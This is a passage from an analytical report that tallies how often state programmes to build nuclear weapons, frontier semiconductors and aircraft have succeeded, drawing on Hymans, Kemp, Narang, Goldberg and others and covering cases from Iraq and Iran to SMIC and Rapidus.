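The treaty may also have raised the failure rate by changing which states tried to build nuclear weapons. Hymans wants to explain why states that broke the rules did so badly, and sets aside why most states kept them. But if the treaty and American guarantees persuaded capable countries such as Sweden, West Germany and Japan not to try, the states that still tried after 1970 were less capable on average. The failure rate would then rise even if no state managed its project worse than before. With so few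 cases, it is hard to say how much of the decline in success comes from this change.

Mismanagement explains only some of the failures. It fits Iraq and Libya well, and Yugoslavia fairly well, but South Korea and Brazil stopped for political reasons, and bombing ended Syria's effort. Management is also easy to overrate in hindsight, because a general whose project succeeded is more likely to be remembered as a brilliant manager. A ministry forecasting a new programme can assess the country's institutions, but it can't know whether the leader will appoint a good manager, like China's Nie Rongzhen, or a bad one, like Iraq's Hussein Kamel. China would have seemed unlikely to succeed in 1955 if judged by its institutions alone.

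### Whether technology is still a barrier

Other researchers think that nearly any state could now build the bomb if it wanted to. R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former US State Department adviser on proliferation, studied the history of the gas centrifuge, which most recent proliferators have used to enrich uranium. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concludes that nearly all states could build a basic centrifuge of 1960s design without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. He relies on the record of about twenty countries and on declassified American and British government studies. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, he says his team also interviewed technical directors of programmes in nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran.

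Kemp found that technology was once an obstacle but stopped being one during the 1970s and 1980s. Centrifuges stayed the same, but ordinary manufacturing improved enough to make them. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), a news report on the study, 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could now muster. Jenkins, in a commentary, puts the number at 13 of the 20 states that have built enrichment facilities.

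Of the 21 countries, 14 succeeded with few resources, which shows that the task doesn't require a large industrial base. Some of the others may have succeeded with more people, money or foreign help, so 67% is not the success rate for countries that try.

Kemp says the barrier has gone, while Hymans says that states keep running into it. Their conclusions differ partly because they count different things. Kemp counts centrifuges, which are one component of a weapons programme, and Hymans counts weapons, or projects that set out to build them. A state can master the centrifuge and never build a bomb, as Italy and Sweden did. Kemp says that most countries with the technology have stopped there, apparently content to have the option. His evidence is therefore about what states are able to do if they choose, while Hymans's is about what happened to governments that did try to build weapons.

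They even agree about the programmes that fared worst. Kemp accepts that a state must still know how to run a research programme, and he thinks Libya, and possibly Iraq, were held back by their own political and bureaucratic institutions. He would keep export controls partly because they can make such weaknesses worse. He also thinks the controls slow the spread of better centrifuges.

Kemp and Hymans disagree mainly about how many states have this weakness. Kemp thinks it affects a small subset, while Hymans thinks it affects most developing countries. If Kemp is right, the 33% rate since 1970 is out of date for most countries, and the main thing left to predict is whether they want a bomb. If Hymans is right, the rate still holds for many countries, however easy the machines are to make.

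The historical record can't settle this, because few states have tried recently. Of the ten projects on Hymans's list that began since 1970, only Syria's began after 1985. The other nine started before or during the years when, by Kemp's account, the barrier was falling, so a state that started today might do better. But the states most likely to start are the isolated dictatorships that Hymans expects to manage such projects badly, so Kemp's average developing country may be the wrong comparison.

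### Four ways to pursue a bomb

Narang (2017), in *Strategies of Nuclear Proliferation*, argues that scholars debated why states seek nuclear weapons but neglected how they try to get them. He identifies four strategies and holds that the choice among them affects the chance of success. A state that sprints builds openly and as fast as it can. In sheltered pursuit, a great power protects or tolerates the programme for reasons of its own. A hider works in secret and hopes to finish before anyone notices. A hedger develops useful technology but deliberately stops short of a weapon.

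*Nuclear Proliferation Is Nuclear Strategy* (Shaw 2022), another review of the book, sets out in order the questions that determine which of these strategies a state chooses. A state without an acute security threat only hedges. So does a threatened state with a formal guarantee from a great power, such as Japan, which has let Washington know that it might reconsider if the guarantee weakened. A threatened state without a guarantee also hedges if its politicians can't agree on whether to build a bomb, as in Sweden. If they agree to build one, the strategy depends on whether outsiders could stop the programme by force or sanctions. A state strong enough to ignore them sprints, while a vulnerable one looks for shelter and hides if it finds none.

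By Narang's count at least 29 countries have made some effort towards nuclear weapons, 19 have actively tried to build them and ten have succeeded. His totals are close to Bleek's. Dividing the 19 by strategy produces a much sharper contrast than dividing them by date:

| Strategy | States | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinting | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, India | 6 of 6 |
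| Sheltered pursuit | Israel, Pakistan, North Korea | 3 of 3 |
| Hiding | South Africa, Iraq, Libya, Syria and others | 1 of 10 |
| Hedging | Japan, West Germany, Sweden, Switzerland, Argentina, Brazil and others | None, by design |

Of the states that relied on hiding their nuclear weapons programmes, only South Africa built a weapon. The others were caught or gave up. Narang thinks South Africa's remote location helped, because neither superpower could watch it closely. The United States suspected a programme but had little firm information about it.

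As Switzer points out, only major powers can sprint, and all of them already have nuclear weapons. A newcomer can therefore only shelter or hide. These two strategies succeeded in four of 13 attempts, or 31%, which is close to the 33% for projects since 1970, although the two groups of states differ. The 31% combines two very different records, since sheltering succeeded in all three attempts and hiding in only one of ten. A government that knew it had a protector could expect to do far better than 31%, and one that knew it had none should expect something nearer one in ten. The rule of succession, which adjusts for the small samples, gives estimates of 80% and 17%.

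These success rates are less clear-cut than they look, because a state's strategy is often clear only in retrospect. A finance ministry can't know at the start of a programme whether a protector will turn up. Pakistan started in 1972, but the shelter that Narang describes came from American interest in fighting the Soviet Union in Afghanistan after the invasion at the end of 1979. Pakistan had no such protection for its first seven years. Counting it as a hider raises the hiders' record to two successes in eleven, or 18%, and leaves only two sheltered states. Hiding looks worse than it is when a hider that lasts long enough to find a protector is counted as a sheltered success.

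Narang's sequence of questions accounts for more than 85% of the historical cases, but he developed it to explain those same cases, so the fit is weaker evidence than it seems. Switzer calls it a rule of thumb rather than a testable model, and objects that a signed defence pact matters less than whether the government believes its protector will honour it. Shaw adds that Narang studied only states that had considered the bomb, so his theory can't explain why most countries never considered it.

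Narang and Hymans also offer competing explanations for several of the same failures. Narang emphasises that outsiders discovered the secret programmes and stopped them, while Hymans emphasises that the programmes were badly managed anyway. Libya and Iraq fit both explanations, partly because secrecy makes good management harder, for instance by forcing a programme to buy from smugglers. North Korea is a more informative case. It is a personal dictatorship, the kind of regime Hymans expects to do badly, and it took 29 years, but it succeeded because China shielded it for long enough. If outsiders don't stop a programme, poor management can apparently delay it for decades without ending it.

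### Prevention by force, and the open case of Iran

Governments have several times tried to stop a nuclear programme by bombing it, with mixed results. Israel's strike on Iraq in 1981 seems to have backfired. Hymans argues that the reactor was no real threat, and that the attack set off the secret weapons project that followed. The 1991 war ended that project, and inspectors then went in to find and dismantle what was left. Syria is not known to have tried again after Israel bombed its reactor in 2007. Narang observes that leaders who hide a programme often think they risk losing only the programme, and Assad stayed in power for another 17 years after the strike.

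Iran has been the largest test of this policy. Hymans dates its project to 1985, though Iran denies that it has ever sought a bomb. Progress was so slow that early in 2013 Israeli intelligence estimated that Iran couldn't have a weapon before 2015 or 2016, and Hymans suspected that the country's best scientists didn't want to build one for their rulers. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its uranium enrichment in an agreement with the United States and other powers. Narang calls it a rare instrument that moved a state back from hiding to hedging. The United States later abandoned the agreement.

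In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, and the United States joined strikes on its nuclear sites during the 12-day conflict. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and further strikes hit nuclear facilities. President Trump said he had to stop Iran from getting a weapon, but NDTV reported that most experts had thought it was years away from one. Later in 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi told the UN Security Council that since June 2025 the agency had seen no repairs or rebuilding at any of the damaged facilities.

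The IAEA cannot say what has happened to Iran's enriched uranium, because its inspectors have been unable to check on it since the strikes of June 2025. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade and far above the 3.67% limit in the 2015 agreement. Hürriyet Daily News reported in November 2026 that inspectors had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but had no access to other facilities. Without that access, the IAEA could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of military use. In September, the agency's board had referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, for the first time in 20 years.

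In 2013 Hymans warned that bombing Iran could bring its first weapon closer by rallying reluctant scientists behind the government. He cited reports that many students at Iran's top universities had switched to nuclear subjects after the assassination of a young chemical engineer. Grossi's finding does not support that prediction so far, but it is weak evidence against it because it covers repairs to damaged sites, and Iran could be working elsewhere. Kemp considers a secret centrifuge programme extremely hard to detect, and outsiders missed most of Iraq's nuclear work for nearly a decade after 1981.

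Iran is therefore still coded "open". It has no known weapon, so it hasn't reached the goal, but it hasn't verifiably given up the effort either. Nobody can show that the strikes ended it while inspectors can't account for the uranium. In Iraq, inspectors settled the question after 1991 by inspecting on the ground. If they regained access to Iran's sites, accounted for the material and found no weapons work, the code could change to "stopped by choice" or "ended by others' action", depending on why the work had stopped. A test explosion would change it to "reached".

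Iran's nuclear weapons programme had lasted 41 years by 2026 on Hymans's dating, longer than any finished project on his list. Including the 15 years since he compiled the list lowers the success rate of the later programmes from 1.9 to 1.7 per hundred programme-years. This may still overcount the years of real effort, because Narang would class some of them as hedging.

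## Semiconductors

The best chips keep improving, so by the time a state masters one generation, the leaders are usually selling a later one. Of eleven completed national chip programmes, all eventually produced working chips of roughly the kind they aimed for, but only three caught up with the leaders.

Those eleven cases are this report's own tally, so the selection is open to argument. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2024) reviews how governments built chip industries in Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and China, and catalogues 58 policies from 2010 to 2022, but it doesn't list every attempt with its outcome.

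### Why the frontier keeps moving

A chip is a small piece of silicon that carries transistors, tiny switches that process or store data. Manufacturers keep shrinking the transistors to make chips faster and more efficient. They name each generation after a length in nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre, but the number no longer matches any physical dimension (Yole Group, *Capacity, geography and the rise of advanced nodes in the semiconductor industry*). A new generation reached mass production about every two years from 1999 to 2020, based on the dates in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn, 2020).

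Each generation of chips needs better machines, above all for lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a disc of silicon called a wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), with a wavelength of 13.5 nm, and only the Dutch company ASML sells them. According to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*, only EUV can economically mass-produce complex chips from the 5 nm generation on.

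The machines are the main reason that chip factories (fabs) cost so much. Thompson and Spanuth (2021), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, calculated that the cost of a leading-edge fab rose by 11% a year for 25 years. It was about $7 billion in 2017, and Bown and Wang (2024) put it at around $20 billion. Fixed costs, including the cost of developing each process, grew by 13% a year, while chip sales grew by only 5%. A firm therefore had to take market share from its rivals to stop its fixed cost per chip from rising.

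Thompson and Spanuth found that the number of firms with a leading-edge chip fab fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four in 2014–16: Intel, Samsung, Taiwan's TSMC and GlobalFoundries. GlobalFoundries dropped out in 2018, and the other three are now moving to 2 nm processes.

Khan and Flynn counted the chipmakers that in 2019 could make, or planned to make, chips of each size or smaller:

| Generation | First mass production | Chipmakers | Of which Chinese | Of which Japanese |
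|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 nm | 1999 | 94 | 19 | 18 |
| 130 nm | 2001 | 72 | 18 | 10 |
| 90 nm | 2003 | 48 | 16 | 7 |
| 65 nm | 2005 | 36 | 13 | 6 |
| 45 nm | 2007 | 26 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 nm | 2009 | 20 | 6 | 1 |
| 22 nm | 2012 | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 16 nm | 2014 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 nm | 2016 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The counts for older generations include firms that reached them years after the leaders did. China had more firms than any other country at 90 nm and 65 nm, but only one at 16 nm and none at more advanced nodes. A state can enter the industry a few generations behind the leaders much more easily than it can catch up with them.

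### Three programmes that caught up

In 1976 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) brought five rival companies into a four-year project on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which meant packing far more transistors onto a chip. The five were Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba. The state paid roughly 40% of the project's cost of about 70 billion yen. About a hundred researchers worked in a shared laboratory on problems all the firms faced, such as printing finer patterns, while each firm developed its own products.

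By the end of 1981, Japanese companies were making about 70% of the world's 64-kilobit memory chips, then the newest generation. They reached parity about five years after the project began, but catching up was harder than that suggests. Japanese firms had been licensing American technology since the 1950s, and MITI decided which firm got each licence. Goldberg and colleagues report that officials forced changes in the Japanese firms' favour in 40% of the agreements submitted to them.

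South Korea started from much further behind. It named semiconductors as a strategic product in its economic plan for 1977 to 1981, when its income per person was about the same as Guatemala's. Samsung began investing heavily in memory chips in 1983, when it bought a 64-kilobit design from the American firm Micron, and it had a working chip by the end of the year. The government protected the home market and founded a research institute, ETRI, which coordinated research with Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the state paid for most of the country's chip research through the 1980s, and the three groups had 22 alliances with foreign firms in 1983–85.

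Samsung paid for its own factories, however, and kept investing through a slump in the mid-1980s that drove American competitors out. In 1992, nine years after it entered the market and 15 years after the government's plan began, it became the largest maker of DRAM, the standard working memory in computers. Korean firms have stayed at the frontier of memory chips since.

Taiwan had no conglomerates that could make such a bet, so the state built the industry itself. In 1976 its Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) licensed an ageing process from RCA, an American electronics company, and sent engineers there to learn it. ITRI opened a pilot plant a year later and then passed the technology to new companies, including TSMC in 1987. The state took nearly half of TSMC's shares, and the Dutch firm Philips took more than a quarter and supplied technology. TSMC was a foundry, a company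 that makes only chips designed by others.

Taiwan took far longer to catch up than Korea did. The early foundries were "within shooting range" of the leading companies by about 2000, according to an account in Communications of the ACM. TSMC overtook Intel only with its 7 nm chips in 2018, 42 years after the RCA licence and 31 years after TSMC's founding.

All three countries relied on foreign technology. Goldberg and colleagues found no chip industry outside the United States that developed without a large amount of it. American firms were willing to share their technology, partly because of antitrust policy, and all three countries were American allies in the Cold War. Japanese firms shared much less with Korean firms because they expected the Korean firms to become competitors.

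### Programmes that fell short

The Soviet Union made the new town of Zelenograd, outside Moscow, its centre for microelectronics in 1962. Its engineers produced chips throughout the Cold War, but the authorities often told them to copy American designs, so they were always behind by at least the time it took to copy. The United States and its allies also restricted sales of chipmaking machines to the Soviet Union. Soviet chipmakers lacked the large consumer market that gave Japanese firms the volume of orders they needed to improve.

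East Germany's leaders decided in 1977 to build up microelectronics. In September 1988 the state company Carl Zeiss Jena presented the party leader, Erich Honecker, with a sample of a 1-megabit memory chip, about two years after Japanese firms had begun selling theirs. The chip never got beyond pilot production. A year later the head of state planning, Gerhard Schürer, told the party leadership that the country's chips cost several times the international level and needed more than 3 billion marks a year in subsidies. The industry couldn't compete once the border opened. The programme reached its threshold if a sample chip is enough to count, but it failed badly on cost and volume.

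Western Europe had good access to American and Japanese technology but still did not catch up. Governments and firms shared the cost of the Joint European Submicron Silicon Initiative (JESSI), which ran from 1989 to 1996 with a planned budget of almost 4 billion ecus (the euro's forerunner). Philips pulled out of its part of the memory work in 1990, and Siemens turned to IBM and Toshiba to develop later memory chips.

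JESSI is the hardest case to code. In 2001, Siemens's former chip business, Infineon, became the first company to mass-produce memory chips on larger, 300 mm wafers, so Europe was briefly close to the frontier. But Infineon's memory spin-off went bankrupt in 2009, and no European firm makes leading-edge chips today. ASML also took part in JESSI, so the programme may have helped build the company that now supplies every leading-edge chipmaker, even though it failed to keep Europe's own chipmakers at the frontier.

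A state-owned group in Singapore founded Chartered Semiconductor in 1987, the same year as TSMC, and Chartered soon entered the same business. It became one of the largest foundries but struggled to make money, and an Abu Dhabi state investor bought it in 2009. The new owner merged it into GlobalFoundries, formed that year from the factories of the American chipmaker AMD. GlobalFoundries took over IBM's chip plants in 2015 and licensed a 14 nm process from Samsung.

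In August 2018 GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process because it didn't expect enough orders to justify the investment. EMSNow's *Revenue per Wafer Rising As Demand Grows for sub-7nm IC Processes* reports that TSMC, the only specialist foundry making 7 nm chips in 2019, earned 13% more per wafer that year than in 2014, while GlobalFoundries and the other foundries behind it earned less. GlobalFoundries' owner, Abu Dhabi, could have afforded to continue, so "stopped by choice" fits slightly better than "failed", though the reasons were commercial.

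Malaysia's state investment fund backed SilTerra, a foundry set up in 1995 that began production around 2001 using a process from the American firm LSI Logic. SilTerra made working chips but stayed several generations behind the leading chipmakers and rarely made a profit. The fund sold it in 2021 to a Malaysian technology company and a Chinese investor.

### Subsidies and learning by doing

Governments subsidise chipmakers partly because production costs fall with experience. A new process produces many faulty chips at first, and engineers gradually find out why. Economists call this learning by doing. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) studied seven generations of DRAM from 1974 to 1992 and estimated an average learning rate of 20%, meaning that each doubling of a firm's total experience cuts its cost per chip by about a fifth. Firms learned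 three times as much from making a chip themselves as from a rival making one, and as much from foreign rivals as from domestic ones.

Goldberg and colleagues found a similar rate, about 22%, for other kinds of chips. They used a survey of companies that ordered chips from foundries between 2004 and 2019. In their model, the cost of a chip is proportional to

H^(−0.36), where H = own output + 0.18 × own output of other generations + 0.14 × other countries' output of the same generation

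A foundry learns about seven times as much from a wafer it makes itself as from one made abroad. But production abroad is usually so large that a latecomer learns more from it in total than from its own.

Suppose the leader has made 50 million wafers of one generation, other established producers another 50 million and a latecomer five million. Leaving aside experience with other generations, the latecomer's costs would be about 50% higher than the leader's. If denial cut the latecomer off from everyone else's experience, its costs would be about 140% higher than the leader's. A subsidy large enough to cover the first gap might be far too small to cover the second.

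A subsidy can help a latecomer survive until its costs fall, but the benefit lasts only if the production experience it gains is still useful for the next generation of chips. Irwin and Klenow found that little experience carried over between generations of DRAM. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that it carried over widely in another kind of memory chip, and Goldberg and colleagues found some carry-over outside memory. The more experience carries over, the further ahead the leader starts each generation. This may be one reason Korea caught up faster in DRAM than Taiwan did in processors and other logic chips, but studies of three different products can't prove it.

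The leader can also use learning by doing against its followers. Goldberg and colleagues estimate that Taiwanese foundries, mainly TSMC, gave up about 9 percentage points of profit margin by pricing low to gain experience. A latecomer has to match those prices even though its costs are higher.

After Japan took the lead in memory chips, the United States used public money to try to catch up. In 1987 it set up Sematech, a research consortium of American chipmakers. Irwin and Klenow (1996) argue that spillovers between firms may justify this kind of support, because a firm that pays for research doesn't get all the benefit. American chipmakers regained the largest share of world sales in the early 1990s. But Intel's success in processors and Korea's competition with Japan in memory also contributed, so it's hard to say how much Sematech mattered.

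### When the technology changes course

Keun Lee, a South Korean economist, argues that when latecomers overtake the leaders, they usually do it by taking a different path during a "window of opportunity", such as the arrival of a new technology, a slump or shift in demand, or a change in government policy. Leaders hesitate to abandon methods they have invested heavily in, while latecomers have less to lose by switching.

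Samsung fits this account quite well. It built new factories during slumps, when its rivals were cutting back, and moved to 8-inch wafers in the early 1990s, while Japanese firms were more cautious about giving up 6-inch ones. TSMC benefited as more companies designed chips without owning a fab.

However, a window of opportunity is much easier to identify after a latecomer has used it. Chartered had the same opportunity as TSMC, in the same year, and missed it. A fair test would list every major shift in the industry and count how often latecomers overtook the leaders and how often the leaders kept their position. The move to EUV would count against Lee's argument. This major change in technology made catching up harder for China because only one company sold the machines and governments could block their export.

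### China's repeated attempts

China has been trying to build a chip industry since the 1960s. Project 908, which began in 1990, was supposed to give a company in Wuxi a modern production line with technology from the American firm Lucent. Approvals, purchasing and construction took about seven years, and by then the line was badly out of date. Project 909 went faster. The state put about $1 billion into Hua Hong, a Shanghai company whose joint venture with NEC started making memory chips in 1999. Memory chip prices collapsed in 2001, and the venture switched to making older kinds of chips for other companies.

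Goldberg and colleagues favour the political scientist John Minnich's explanation for why China did worse than its neighbours. Until the 2010s, China could not demand technology from foreign chipmakers in return for access to its market, the way it did with foreign carmakers, because it bought too few chips for its own consumers. Its bargaining power increased as the domestic market grew.

SMIC, now China's leading foundry, opened in Shanghai in 2000 under Richard Chang, a veteran of the American and Taiwanese industries. By early 2020 it could make small numbers of 14 nm chips. Khan and Flynn attribute this to large subsidies, theft of Taiwanese intellectual property and the recruitment of perhaps a thousand engineers from Taiwan. TSMC sued SMIC twice over trade secrets, and SMIC settled both times.

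#### How much China has spent

In 2014 China set up a national investment fund for chips, known as the Big Fund, with about 139 billion yuan. A second round in 2019 raised 204 billion and a third in 2024 raised 344 billion, or about $47 billion. Provinces and cities added much more.

Whether China's support for its chip industry is unusually generous depends on the measure. Khan and Flynn found that state subsidies equaled more than 40% of SMIC's revenue from 2014 to 2018, compared with 1% to 3% for Intel, TSMC and Samsung. But SMIC was so much smaller that the four companies received similar total amounts. Goldberg and colleagues compare whole countries and conclude that China isn't an outlier. It announced $42 of support for every $1,000 of GDP between 2010 and 2022, less than South Korea's $51.

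That comparison understates China's advantage, because a fab doesn't cost more in a larger economy. The same figures work out to about $500 billion of announced support in China and about $75 billion in South Korea. By now, a lack of money probably doesn't explain why China is still behind the frontier.

#### Export controls

The Dutch government has not let ASML sell EUV machines to China since 2019. In October 2022 the United States barred exports to China of the most advanced AI chips and the tools for making advanced chips, and barred Americans from helping Chinese firms make advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands tightened their own controls on chipmaking tools in 2023. The United States later relaxed some of its rules and allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful AI chips to China.

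SMIC reached 7 nm anyway, and one of its 7 nm chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023. SMIC used older machines that print with deep ultraviolet light (DUV) and exposed the same layer several times to get finer patterns. Every extra exposure takes time and adds a chance of error, so fewer chips work and each working chip costs more.

Khan and Flynn predicted in 2020 that without EUV China couldn't get past 7 nm for the foreseeable future. Six years later that is still roughly true. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Ariel Lee, 2026) describes a Huawei phone chip made with a later version of SMIC's process. The transistors are more densely packed than before, but the process is still in the 7 nm class, and the chip is significantly less efficient than foreign competitors' chips.

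In 2020 SMIC was three generations behind the leading chipmakers. It was starting on 14 nm, roughly equivalent to the leaders' 16 nm generation of 2014, while they were moving to 5 nm. In late 2026 it is still about three generations behind, with a 7 nm process while the leaders move to 2 nm. China has kept pace in generations despite tightening export controls, but its lag has grown from six years to eight, measured from the year the leaders first mass-produced the same generation.

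SMIC can't yet make enough of these chips either. Liang and Li argue in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (2026) that this limits China's AI chips more immediately than the quality of its designs does. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives a target of 100,000 wafers, presumably per month, within one to two years, up from fewer than 20,000. Hua Hong is preparing to become the country's second 7 nm producer with Huawei's help, according to a Reuters story relayed in CNews' *Китайский гигант микроэлектроники запускает выпуск ИИ-чипов на новом техпроцессе* (2026). Hua Hong planned to start with a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

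#### Chinese chipmaking machines

China is also trying to replace the machines that it can't buy. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secretive project in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine. According to TrendForce's (2025) summary of the report, the team finished the prototype early that year, partly with components from older ASML machines. The prototype could generate EUV light but hadn't produced a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Precision optics remained a major problem, according to a longer extract on the industry forum SemiWiki.

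China is further along with DUV. In July 2026, Potkin reported in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* that a state-owned company in Shanghai had begun making the type of machine SMIC uses for its advanced chips. The company reportedly planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The machines still needed testing and were far from matching ASML's. Analysts at JP Morgan Chase said that making a handful of tools is very different from making tools reliable enough for mass production.

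Khan and Flynn argued that China would find it nearly impossible to develop or even maintain advanced fabs if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands refused to sell it equipment. The three countries have never cut off all sales. Chinese firms still buy less advanced DUV machines in large numbers, and China accounted for about 16% of ASML's sales in the first half of 2026. If the new Chinese DUV machines work well, a complete ban would do less damage than it would have in 2020.

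The controls have also given Chinese companies a reason to buy from each other. SMIC had record revenue of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 90.8% of it from China, according to *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma Jingjing, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times. Japan's and Korea's chipmakers once used this kind of demand to build experience. But SMIC's sales in China are little evidence of whether it could compete abroad.

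The American think tank ITIF (2024) judged China perhaps two years behind in designing logic chips and several years further behind in memory and equipment. *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread* (Ma Tong, 2026), also in the Global Times, reports that the memory maker CXMT has since begun mass production of its fifth-generation DRAM. Memory may therefore be where a Chinese firm first catches up, as it was for Korea.

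The catch-up effort China began in 2014 has neither succeeded nor failed after twelve years. China had not reached the frontier in the decades before the 2022 export controls, so being denied foreign technology can't be the only obstacle. But SMIC's lack of EUV lithography machines is now clearly one of the largest.

### Rapidus, Japan's second attempt

Japan lost its lead in memory chips to Korea, and by 2019 no Japanese firm was making or planning 10 nm chips. In 2022 the government backed a new company, Rapidus, which aims to go straight to 2 nm. IBM supplied the basic technology, and eight large Japanese companies put in a small amount of starting capital. By 2025 the state had committed more than 1.7 trillion yen. That year Rapidus opened a pilot line in Hokkaido and made its first 2 nm test transistors. It plans to begin mass production in 2027.

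Rapidus can buy EUV machines and has a willing foreign partner, two advantages that China lacks. But Rapidus has never made earlier generations of chips in volume, and it needs to win customers from TSMC. GlobalFoundries also had a wealthy state owner and a licensed process, but gave up for lack of customers.

### The success rate

For chips, threshold success means a state-backed firm made working chips of the kind its programme aimed at, even with a licensed process and imported machines. Requiring purely domestic technology would exclude Taiwan and South Korea. Frontier success requires only lasting parity in one major type of chip, such as memory.

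All eleven finished programmes achieved threshold success, but the tally probably omits some programmes that never made a chip. Wuhan Hongxin, for example, set out in 2017 to make 14 nm and 7 nm chips with local government backing and collapsed within about four years without producing any. The tally also omits India's state chipmaker, whose factory burnt down in 1989.

Three of the eleven (27%) reached the frontier. The rule of succession gives 31%, with a 90% interval of 12% to 53%. The negotiator, who leaves out GlobalFoundries because its owner chose to stop, gets 30%. Including the two open programmes would give 23% if both fail and 38% if both succeed. Coding JESSI as a success would raise the 27% to 36%, and adding Wuhan Hongxin and the Indian company as failures would lower it to 23%.

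All three successes began by 1983. None of the six finished programmes that started later reached the frontier, which gives later programmes a one in eight chance of success under the rule of succession. If start dates made no difference, a split this sharp would occur about 6% of the time. But the comparison is fragile, because dating Taiwan's programme from the founding of TSMC in 1987 raises that probability to 28%. The rising cost of fabs is a good independent reason to expect later programmes to do worse, so a state that starts now probably has a less than 27% chance of success.

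Access to foreign technology may also help explain which programmes caught up. The four programmes in communist countries, which faced Western export restrictions to varying degrees, all failed to reach the frontier, while three of the other seven succeeded. If the three successes were distributed at random among the eleven programmes, all three would fall in the second group about 21% of the time. The case that foreign technology matters therefore depends more on the histories of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan than on the count.

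| State or group | Start | Threshold success | Frontier success | Outcome at the frontier | Years taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1962 | Yes | No | Failed | 29 |
| Japan (VLSI project) | 1976 | Yes | Yes, in memory | Reached | 5 |
| Taiwan (ITRI and TSMC) | 1976 | Yes | Yes, in logic | Reached | 42 |
| East Germany | 1977 | Yes, as a sample | No | Failed | 13 |
| South Korea | 1983 | Yes | Yes, in memory | Reached | 9 |
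| Singapore (Chartered) | 1987 | Yes | No | Failed | 22 |
| Western Europe (JESSI) | 1989 | Yes | No | Failed | 7 |
| China (Project 908) | 1990 | Yes, but late | No | Failed | 7 |
| Malaysia (SilTerra) | 1995 | Yes | No | Failed | 26 |
| China (Project 909) | 1996 | Yes | No | Failed | 5 |
| Abu Dhabi (GlobalFoundries) | 2009 | Yes | No | Stopped by choice | 9 |
| China (since the Big Fund) | 2014 | Yes | Not yet | Open | 12 by 2026 |
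| Japan (Rapidus) | 2022 | Not yet | Not yet | Open | 4 by 2026 |

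## Aircraft and jet engines

A state that wants to catch up in aviation can aim for an airliner that sells, a modern fighter or a modern jet engine. Of nine attempts at an airliner, six put one into regular service, but only Airbus and Brazil's Embraer drew level with the leading manufacturers. Most attempts at a fighter also produced one, usually late and with a foreign engine. Engines have been harder, with only two of five attempts getting one into regular service. These rates come from a tally of well-documented cases, because no published census lists these programmes, and a different selection would change them somewhat.

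### How Airbus caught up with Boeing

In the late 1960s American companies built most of the airliners flown outside the communist countries. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to develop a wide-body airliner together, and in December 1970 they set up Airbus to build and sell it. Spain joined a year later. Britain had pulled out in 1969, although a British company still made the wings, and Britain rejoined as a partner in 1979.

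The first Airbus, the A300, entered service in 1974. It was the first wide-body with only two engines, which made it cheaper to run than its three-engined American rivals. Even so, Airbus went more than a year in 1976 and 1977 without a single order. It broke into the American market by lending four aircraft to Eastern Air Lines, which then bought 23 in 1978. The smaller A320 followed in 1988 and sold far better. In 2003, 33 years after its founding, Airbus delivered 305 airliners and Boeing delivered 281. Airbus has stayed roughly level or ahead since.

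The partner governments paid for most of this through launch aid, a loan for developing a new model that the manufacturer repays with a fixed sum from each sale. A government that lends €3 billion and collects €6 million per aircraft recovers the loan, before interest, after 500 deliveries. If airlines buy only 100, it gets back €600 million and loses the rest. Launch aid therefore moves most of the risk of a failed model from the company to the taxpayer, which is why a private bank wouldn't lend on the same terms.

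The United States and the European Community agreed in 1992 to cap government loans for developing new airliners at a third of a model's development cost. In 2004 the United States abandoned that agreement and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) about support for Airbus, and Europe complained about American support for Boeing. Both sides largely won their cases. By the American government's account, the WTO found that Airbus had received $18 billion in subsidised financing. A WTO panel put the subsidies to Boeing at $5.3 billion or more, much of it through research for NASA. The WTO allowed the United States to impose tariffs on $7.5 billion of European trade a year and Europe to do the same on about $4 billion of American trade. In 2021 the two sides suspended the tariffs for five years.

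The WTO panel also concluded that Airbus could not have launched its aircraft when and as it did without launch aid. But Airbus had other advantages too. Its partners had built jets before, they chose a kind of aircraft that no American company was selling, and two of the three American manufacturers were in trouble. Lockheed gave up airliners in the early 1980s, and Boeing bought McDonnell Douglas in 1997. A latecomer today would face two strong incumbents, Airbus and Boeing.

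### Technical and commercial success

Britain and France had already tried to overtake the United States with Concorde, which they agreed to develop in 1962. The aircraft was an engineering success. It carried passengers across the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003, and no airliner has done so since.

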